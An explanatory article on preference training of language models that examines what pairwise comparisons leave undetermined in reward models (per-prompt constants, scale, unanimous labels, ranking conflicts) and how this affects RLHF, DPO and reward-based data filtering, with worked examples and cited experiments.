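# What preference training leaves unconstrained: relative objectives and the absolute behavior of language models

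## What does a preference comparison tell a training procedure?

Preference training methods adjust a language model using judgements about which of several answers is better. Developers apply them after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. They shape the style and helpfulness of a chatbot's answers and which requests it refuses. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT's release.

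Preference judgements rank answers to the same prompt relative to one another. Many properties that developers want from a finished model are absolute, such as a low chance of giving dangerous instructions or a high chance of giving a correct answer. A ranking does not by itself determine how likely the model is to give either kind of answer.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

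A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The next-token probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a complete response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x). The distribution π over all complete responses is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

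Multiplying many fractions gives a very small number, so training procedures work with logarithms. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log probability of about −44.6, or a probability of roughly 4 in 10²⁰. Even a typical answer is therefore very improbable as an exact string. Adding 1 to a log probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7, whatever its starting value.

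Because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, any probability training removes from one response must go to others. Suppose a model can give only three responses, with softmax inputs of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If training lowers the middle input from 1 to −1, that response falls to 4.2%, and the other two rise to 84.4% and 11.4% even though their inputs did not change. These gains are proportional to the probabilities the two responses already had. A real network computes all its responses with shared parameters, so the gains need not follow that pattern.

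### Why developers collect comparisons

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers used comparisons instead of numerical scores because they found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains. For language models, relative judgements are also often easier to collect than answers written by experts (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

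Few studies have had the same people judge the same items both by comparing them and by rating them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did so in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, with 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings from 1 to 5. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic quality.

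However, the comparisons produced only a ranking in arbitrary units, which didn't show where a painting belonged on the five-point scale. To place the ranking on that scale, the researchers needed an anchor, meaning extra information that fixes the absolute level that comparisons leave open. They used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on most. Two statistical methods gave scores that differed by 0.157 points on average with these anchors and by 0.282 without them. Although paintings are very different from chatbot answers, language-model developers make the same trade-off when they choose comparisons over ratings.

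### What one record contains

A standard preference record consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for winner) and a dispreferred response y_l (l for loser). Every other response the model might give to that prompt is unlabelled. The judge that picks the preferred response may be a paid annotator, a user, another language model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether a mathematical answer is correct.

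Judges often provide more information than a win-or-loss comparison can record. Lambert describes early work in which annotators rated the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, and developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, a strong language model scores answers from several other models. Its builders paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, so a training procedure that uses only the pair has no access to the scores. Christiano and colleagues did keep "equally good" judgments, counting each as half a win for each clip, but they left out pairs that the contractor could not compare.

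Records also differ in where the responses came from. In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy when the current version of the model has just generated them. Work on preference data uses the term more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint (a recently saved version of the model). Off-policy data come from anywhere else. *DCRM* (2025) draws a similar distinction between datasets of responses sampled from the starting model and collections that developers assemble from various models without regard to which model will learn from them. Off-policy data are common because they are easy to reuse. According to Lambert, the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion.

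### From comparisons to scores

To learn from such records, a training procedure needs an assumption that connects choices to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the chance of one response beating another depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

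Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If two responses score 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the first wins with probability 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in ratings predicts who will win.

A reward model is a network that assigns these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over the dataset:

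$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the preferred response scores one point lower.

The Bradley-Terry model is used for convenience, and few people defend it as a description of human judgement. Zhao notes that real labels also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions and disagreement about values. Christiano and colleagues made one allowance for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the right choice is obvious.

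### Two routes to a trained model

The older route, RLHF, has three phases, which Rafailov and colleagues set out in their summary of earlier work. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect comparisons and fit a reward model. In the last phase the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts, is

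$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. Here it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses that the policy generates.

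The number β sets how strong the penalty is for moving away from the reference model. With a very large β the policy stays very close to the reference model, while with a very small one it concentrates on whatever the reward model scores highest. Developers want some penalty because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses and may give high scores to bad text outside that range. The penalty also helps stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

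Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They derived it from the same penalized objective and the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for one record is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

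The loss takes the change in the preferred response's log probability since the start of training, subtracts the corresponding change for the dispreferred response, multiplies the result by β, and treats it as a difference in Bradley-Terry scores. The loss falls as that difference grows.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both changes in log probability are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of the preferred response by 3 and lowered that of the dispreferred response by 2, the difference is 5. Multiplying by β gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. Each update raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, with a larger effect on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. The procedure needs only a fixed file of records, and the model does not have to generate any text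 during training.

### What "better" leaves open

The statement "A is better than B" can be true whether both answers are excellent or both are harmful, and even if the model hardly ever produces either.

Users regularly find both answers bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses arena votes, in which people judge answers from two models side by side. Of these votes, 17.0% were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. A rating built on comparisons has no natural place for a "both are bad" vote. *CoArena* (2026), a system for rating AI agents that operate computers, stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label but counts it as a tie in the Bradley-Terry calculation because it expresses no preference, so two useless performances affect the ratings in the same way as two excellent ones that tie.

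Safety data show that the same preference label can accompany very different absolute levels of safety. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, published 166,800 preference records and, separately, safety labels for individual answers. The harmlessness preference in this dataset marks the safer of two answers, even if both are unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check 43,452 of the pairs. The model classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe and 2.1% of the dispreferred answers as safe. In 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, it classified 6.6% of the preferred answers as unsafe and 87.2% of the dispreferred answers as safe.

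By subtraction, at least 80% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs contained two unsafe answers, and at least 80% of the HH-RLHF pairs contained two safe ones. One small model made these safety judgments, but the difference between the datasets is large enough that it would remain even if many of the judgments were wrong. A training procedure that uses only the preference label receives the same kind of record from both datasets.

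A training procedure can still learn from a comparison between two poor answers, because the difference between them is informative. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs in which even the preferred answer came from a weaker model than the one being trained. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

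A second experiment by Geng and colleagues isolates the effect. A smaller Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But applying DPO to pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and with equal numbers of headings in each pair, it stayed close to the original, at 6.1. The three-versus-two pairs indicated that more headings were better, but not that three were enough.

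A preference label also doesn't show how often the model would produce either answer, which depends largely on where the data came from. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) used 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts to compare the dataset's own answers with answers generated by the models being trained. Every starting model tended to give its own answers the higher probability. The test ranks the two sources by probability but does not measure how rare the dataset's answers were. Still, when a pair is off-policy, meaning the model being trained did not generate it, the label can be accurate even if the model would rarely produce either response. Training then changes the relative odds of two answers that users would seldom have seen, and the answers they do see may not appear in the data.

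## Which changes to a reward can comparisons not detect?

A reward model trained on comparisons gives each response a score. Different sets of scores can give the same predictions for every comparison, and more comparisons can't distinguish between them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing two responses many times identifies the difference between their scores, but not the level of either score.

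### Adding a constant

Take any reward r and add an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The predicted chance of one response beating another becomes

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Comparisons cannot detect a constant added to the scores of all responses to the same prompt. The constant cancels, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, and so does the loss, which depends only on those probabilities. The order of the responses doesn't change either, nor does pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response has the higher score. This property is called shift invariance. The constant can differ between prompts. A developer could add 100 to every score for a question about tax and subtract 50 from every score for a question about chemistry, and the reward model would fit the data equally well.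 Zhao therefore describes the zero level of a reward model as arbitrary for each prompt.

The constant also has no effect on the policy that RLHF aims for. Adding c(x) to the reward changes every policy's average score by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt give the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The constant matters when developers use the scores for something else, such as setting a cut-off for acceptable answers.

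Statisticians usually remove the ambiguity by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists two common conventions, making all the scores sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) needed a convention in *Helping or Herding?* because they wanted to take the median score from several reward models, and a median is meaningless if each model has its own constant. They added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero.

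Such a penalty makes the reward values unique, but they still don't measure how good a response is in absolute terms. It centres the rewards for two excellent answers on zero, just as it does for two harmful ones. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that labels on single responses, such as toxicity ratings, don't leave the absolute level of the reward open.

### Which responses the comparisons connect

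The comparison graph shows which score differences the data determine. It has a dot for each response and a line between any two that a judge has compared. Each group of responses linked by lines, directly or through other responses, has one free constant, so choosing one score in the group settles the rest. If all the responses are linked, there is only one free constant.

Suppose that judges compare A with B many times, and A wins 73% of the time. They also compare C with D, and C wins 73% of the time, but nobody compares a response from one pair with a response from the other. All three of these sets of scores fit the data perfectly:

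| | A | B | C | D | Predicted chance of A beating C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Second set | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| Third set | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 | More than 99.99% |

Two constants are free here, one for A and B and one for C and D. In general, responses in k separate groups leave k constants free.

Preference datasets for language models are usually very disconnected. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that a typical response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Public chatbot leaderboards are at the other extreme. One that they describe had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model.

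A neural network still ranks A against C, because it computes every score from features of the text with the same parameters. For example, A, B, C and D might contain 5, 3, 4 and 1 correct facts and run to 100, 50, 200 and 120 words. Scoring by number of correct facts and scoring by length both order the two labelled pairs correctly, but the first puts A above C and the second puts C above A. Comparisons on other prompts may fit one rule better than the other. If they don't, the ranking of A and C depends on the network's design, its pretraining and the details of its optimization.

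Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a small language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and built five reward models from each copy. On held-out comparisons of summaries and chatbot answers, the accuracy of reward models of the same size had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when used to pick the best of 16 new responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half of the time. Some of those disagreements may have been near-ties, but reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores.

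Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of a connected graph to networks with shared parameters. Their measure of connectivity is low when two scoring functions can nearly agree on the differences in the training pairs and still disagree widely about the responses in the test. They trained a scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four versions on comparisons from UltraFeedback:

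| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, although connectivity does not predict the full ranking. UltraFeedback did best partly because it produced larger gaps between scores. The result is only suggestive, because there are just four datasets and they also differ in subject matter.

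Indirect comparisons can be unreliable even when the comparison graph is connected, because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 produces a large error in the score difference. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider a response i that nearly always beats k, while k beats j only 2% of the time. If the learned chance of i beating k is 98.01%, the Bradley-Terry model gives i a 50% chance of beating j. If the learned chance is 99.99%, their formula gives i a 99.5% chance of beating j (the paper prints 96%).

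Sun and colleagues recommend having judges compare answers to different prompts, which would link more of the graph. With enough such comparisons, the separate constants for each prompt would reduce to one constant for the whole dataset. Removing that last constant requires an item whose value is already known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which an agent collects reward step by step. Unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step if judges can compare short stretches of behaviour with an empty stretch, which earns zero by definition, but a constant remains undetermined if they compare only complete runs from the start. Judges of chatbots also compare complete responses, and no response is worth zero by definition.

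### Disagreement between raters fixes the scale

Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order of the responses and the pairwise accuracy unchanged, but it can change the Bradley-Terry loss. For example, doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the predicted chance that the first response wins from 73% to 88%. If judges prefer the first response 73% of the time, the average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.66, and training pushes the difference between the scores back towards 1.

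The scale is therefore identifiable only because judges sometimes disagree or make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can reveal more about a reward than noiseless ones. A judge who always picks the better option reveals only the order, but if the judge's error rate depends on the difference in reward, the comparisons also reveal the size of that difference. This requires that the errors follow the assumed formula and that the data are unlimited. One label per pair is too few to measure that pair's error rate, so the network has to infer it from similar pairs.

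The scale measures how much judges agree that one response is better, not how much better it is. The Bradley-Terry difference is 4.6 if 99% of judges prefer an answer because it corrects a typing error, but 0.4 if they split 60 to 40 over two completely different answers to a moral question.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to recover the strength of preferences from other evidence, such as how quickly a person answered. In tests with simulated response times, their method matched the Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. The method ranks whole comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial item with a fixed value of zero. That zero refers to a difference between two responses, so it does not fix the level of the individual scores.

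### Unanimous labels and infinite scores

When no label contradicts the scores, the loss keeps falling as the score differences grow. For a pair in which the same response always wins, the loss is 0.31 when that response scores 1 point higher, 0.13 at 2 points, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite difference is optimal. The same applies to a whole dataset if the network can order every pair correctly, because multiplying all the scores by any number above 1 then lowers the loss. A pair in the wrong order limits this growth. If the dispreferred response scores 1 point higher, multiplying the scores by 10 raises that pair's loss from 1.31 to about 10.

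Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, dating from 1957, under which separately estimated scores have a unique finite optimum. Once a convention has fixed the constant, this optimum exists if and only if, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other group. A pair with a single label fails this condition because the losing response has never won.

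Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how badly a single comparison can distort a fitted reward. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The first option has a 73% chance of winning that one comparison, in which case its fitted reward is infinitely higher than the third's. The third option has a 27% chance of winning, in which case its fitted reward is infinitely higher than the first's, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward chooses the third option even though its true reward is 0. They propose gradually replacing the win-or-loss labels with the reward model's predicted probabilities. Other common remedies are penalizing large scores and stopping training early.

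### Why the scale competes with the KL penalty

The scale of the reward matters in RLHF because the objective weighs reward against distance from the reference model. The policy that maximizes the objective has a known form, in which the odds between any two responses are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

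The formula again contains only a difference in scores, and it divides that difference by β. Multiplying the reward by k therefore has the same effect as dividing β by k. The objective itself shows this too:

$$k\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = k\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor k outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best. If β is 0.5 and the rewards of two responses differ by 1, training multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 7.4. Doubling the reward or halving β to 0.25 raises that multiplier to 54.6.

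*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to unanimous labels. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry difference is infinite, and the optimal policy gives the loser zero probability, however large the KL penalty's coefficient β is. The argument also applies when people disagree but the collected labels happen to be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time, and a comparison with only one label is always unanimous.

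The argument concerns the exact optimum, which training doesn't usually reach. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models in practice are underfitted, so their scores stay finite, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They warn that DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), rewards a response for its probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer require an infinite difference in reward.

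Underfitting also makes the final scale depend partly on how long developers trained the reward model and how strongly they penalized large scores. The same β can therefore be a strong restraint with one reward model and a weak one with another.

### Ranked lists, margins and ratings

Some datasets rank several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to these lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. For responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

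$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

Adding the same constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the probability of any ranking, because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 49%, and it is the same with scores of 102, 101 and 100. Doubling the original scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises it to 76%. Ranking four responses together connects all their scores and leaves one constant undetermined, while comparing them as two separate pairs leaves two. However, a ranking doesn't show whether the top response is good. Fitting scores to a single ranking also has no finite optimum, because the top response never loses and raising its score always makes the ranking more likely.

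Margin losses ask for more than the correct order. A common version subtracts a required margin m from the difference in scores:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Developers can set a larger margin, m, when a judge reports a stronger preference. The margin sets a scale for the scores, so rescaling them changes the loss, but adding the same constant to both scores still has no effect because it cancels in the difference. This version of the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. A hinge version, max(0, m − difference), reaches zero when the difference equals the margin and stays there as the difference grows further.

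*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preferences, uses strength ratings to scale the Bradley-Terry loss when training reward models, citing earlier evidence that this works better than a margin. The scaled loss multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by the strength of the preference. This gives strong preferences more weight but doesn't limit the scores when labels are unanimous.

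Regression on ratings is different because it compares each score with a target number. If the rating and the score are both 4, adding 1 to the score raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

The table shows whether each objective stays the same under four changes to the scores. An order-preserving change is any change that keeps the responses to each prompt in the same order, such as replacing scores of 2, 1 and 0 with 10, 1 and 0.

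| Objective | Different constant for each prompt | Same constant for all prompts | Multiplication by a positive number | Any order-preserving change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | Same | Same | Changes | Changes in general |
| Plackett-Luce loss | Same | Same | Changes | Changes in general |
| Margin loss | Same | Same | Changes in general | Changes in general |
| Pairwise accuracy | Same | Same | Same | Same |
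| Regression on ratings | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The first column assumes that every comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

How much of this freedom is harmless depends on how developers use the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only the correct order to identify the best response, and that is enough for picking the highest-scoring of several samples. The order isn't enough for RLHF with a KL penalty, where the sizes of the differences determine how far the probabilities move, or for decisions with uncertain outcomes. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, an even gamble between the best and worst responses has the same average score as the middle response. With scores of 10, 1 and 0, the order is the same, but the gamble's average is five times the middle score.

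### What the scores mean when the Bradley-Terry model is false

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent every pattern of preferences. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of scores reproduces all three results. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, but a Bradley-Terry model has only nine independent score differences to fit them.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the best available approximation, the one that minimizes the KL divergence between the real and predicted win probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the dataset. In a simulation with preferences that violated the model, they increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The learned scores kept approaching the best approximation, but the predicted win probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with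 2.8 points when the preferences fit the model.

They also show that the Bradley-Terry model is true if the preferred and dispreferred responses to a prompt are drawn independently. The fitted score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely a response is among the preferred responses than among the dispreferred ones. Developers break this independence when they create a preferred response by editing the dispreferred one.

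Disagreement between groups of people can also change how the reward ranks responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda score, a response's average chance of beating another drawn at random from the comparison data. The rankings match because, at the optimum, the model's predicted average for each response equals the observed one, and the predicted average rises with the response's reward.

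This order can conflict with a majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60% to 40%, but B always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time. If every pair appears equally often in the dataset, B's average win rate against the other two is 70% and A's is 60%, so the reward model scores B higher. Without C in the dataset, the reward model would score A higher. The order of two responses can depend on which other responses the developers included.

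Recovering each group's scores separately is difficult. Fang and colleagues report a proof that pairwise data do not in general identify a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models. A mixture of two is almost always identifiable if the data cover every pair among at least five items, but preference datasets that compare each response only once fall far short of this.

Uneven attention can distort the fitted scores even when all judges share the same values. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), judges examine some pairs more carefully than others. Careless judgements are closer to coin flips, and under the Bradley-Terry model, near-even choices imply a small difference in quality. In one example with three responses, one pair gets ten times as much attention as another, and the fitted scores reverse the true order. Neither unlimited data nor a more flexible model corrects the error.

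Some pairs may have no meaningful winner. The Bradley-Terry model requires the two responses' chances of winning to add up to 1, so it cannot represent a judge who declines to choose. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a broader theory of choice that allows abstention when two options are too different to compare. Recording abstentions would stop developers from treating such pairs as evidence of equal quality.

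## When does the unfixed level of a reward matter?

Comparisons leave one constant in the scores unfixed for each prompt. The constant has no effect when developers compare responses to the same prompt, but it can change the result when they compare responses to different prompts or compare a score with a fixed number.

### Uses in which the constant cancels

A prompt's constant doesn't change the policy that RLHF aims for, because that policy depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. The constant also has no effect on best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

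The average scores of two language models are also comparable if both models answer the same prompts, because each prompt's constant shifts both averages equally. The constants no longer cancel if the models answer different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning one of four sets of prompts to each of five language models, and repeated the assignment 20 times. Depending on the reward model, the ranking by average score differed from the ranking on all the prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 assignments. Some of these changes in ranking could reflect real differences in difficulty between the sets.

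### Combining a reward with other scores

Developers sometimes add the scores of several reward models. The models' constants then sum to one constant for the prompt, which still cancels when developers compare responses to that prompt. The scale matters more in a sum, because a reward model whose scores range over ten points will outweigh one whose scores range over one point.

Other ways of combining scores do depend on the constants. Some developers take the lowest of several scores, so that a response has to satisfy every reward model. Suppose two reward models give response A scores of 3 and 1, and response B scores of 2 and 2. B wins, because its lowest score is 2 and A's is 1. If the second reward model's constant for this prompt were 5 points higher, that model would give A a 6 and B a 7. A would then win, because its lowest score would be 3 and B's would still be 2. The median that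 Eisenstein and colleagues used has the same weakness.

Putting reward models' scores on the same range doesn't make them comparable. *RewardVerse* (2026) converts the scores of six video reward models to a scale from 1 to 5 and compares them on the same test items. Two of the models gave mostly low scores, and two others gave many scores near the top. Taking the lowest of the six scores would therefore usually mean taking one from a low-scoring model, whatever the quality of the video.

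It is also unsafe to penalize a response by replacing its score with a fixed value. Suppose a developer gives −1 to any response that runs out of space before it finishes. If complete responses to a prompt score between 0 and 3, the unfinished one is the worst. If the reward model's constant for another prompt puts complete responses between −6 and −3, the unfinished one is the best, and training teaches the policy not to finish. Subtracting a fixed amount, such as 5 points from every response that contains a banned phrase, is safe, although the effect of those 5 points depends on the reward's scale.

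### Selecting data across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. They score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep, for example, the top 30%. Responses to a prompt with a high constant are then more likely to be kept, whatever their quality. Common benchmarks for reward models cannot detect this problem because they compare only responses to the same prompt.

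Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to measure it. The evaluator needs a pool of responses, each with a reward score and an independent quality label such as a human rating. The evaluator keeps a fixed share of the pool, taking the highest-scoring responses, and averages their labels. Random selection gives a baseline, and sorting by the labels gives the highest possible result. The evaluator reports pairwise accuracy within prompts separately.

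The researchers then tested whether a reward model selects better data if it learns each prompt's average quality. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The training data had 5,239 prompts with four rated responses each. For one prompt with n responses, let r_j be a response's score, h_j its rating and e_j = r_j − h_j the error. The usual squared error has two parts:

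$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

The bars denote averages over the responses to the prompt. The first part is small when the differences between scores match the differences between ratings. The second is small when the average score matches the average rating. Adding a constant to all the scores for the prompt changes only the second part.

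One version of the training used the full loss. Another shuffled the average ratings among the prompts, so that each prompt usually had the wrong target. The last version dropped the second part of the loss, which left the level free, as Bradley-Terry training does. The versions shared the same data, settings and number of updates, and the researchers ran each with five random seeds. They then selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts:

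| Target for each prompt's average score | Average rating of selected responses (1.7B) | Pairwise accuracy (1.7B) | Average rating of selected responses (0.6B) | Pairwise accuracy (0.6B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled average | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| No target | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At both sizes, the reward model with no target for the average was the most accurate within prompts but selected worse data than the one with the correct averages, so a developer who chose among these models by pairwise accuracy would pick the wrong one for filtering data. At 1.7 billion parameters, the data it selected was rated 0.118 points lower on average (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and the rating was lower for all five seeds. That is a substantial loss, given that random selection scored 2.850 and perfect sorting 3.808. Using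 the correct averages increased the gain over random selection by nearly a third.

Another experiment included ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The researchers trained the same models on 6,667 pairs from a later dataset, HelpSteer2, and tested selection on HelpSteer. At 1.7 billion parameters, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.222 with the correct averages and 3.042 with Bradley-Terry training. The free level explains only part of this 0.180-point gap, because the version with no target for the average, which also left the level free, reached 3.162. That version still learned from the sizes of the rating differences, which win-or-loss labels omit.

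The benefit was mostly limited to selection across prompts, as the theory predicts. In the same experiment, the correct averages beat the shuffled ones by 0.078 points for selection from the whole pool. For selection of the best of four responses to each prompt, the advantage was 0.021 points and could have been due to chance.

### Why subtracting each prompt's average makes selection worse

One remedy for an arbitrary constant is to estimate it and subtract it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this method, called reference centering, on six published reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two small language models generated 12 reference responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts. The researchers then subtracted the references' average score from the score of every candidate response to the same prompt, which left the ranking of each prompt's candidates unchanged.

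Selection became worse with all six reward models. The average rating of the selected 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, from starting values of 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would have averaged 2.83. The average also fell when the researchers kept 10% or 70% of the responses. When two Claude models rated the responses directly, the drops were 0.098 and 0.215 points.

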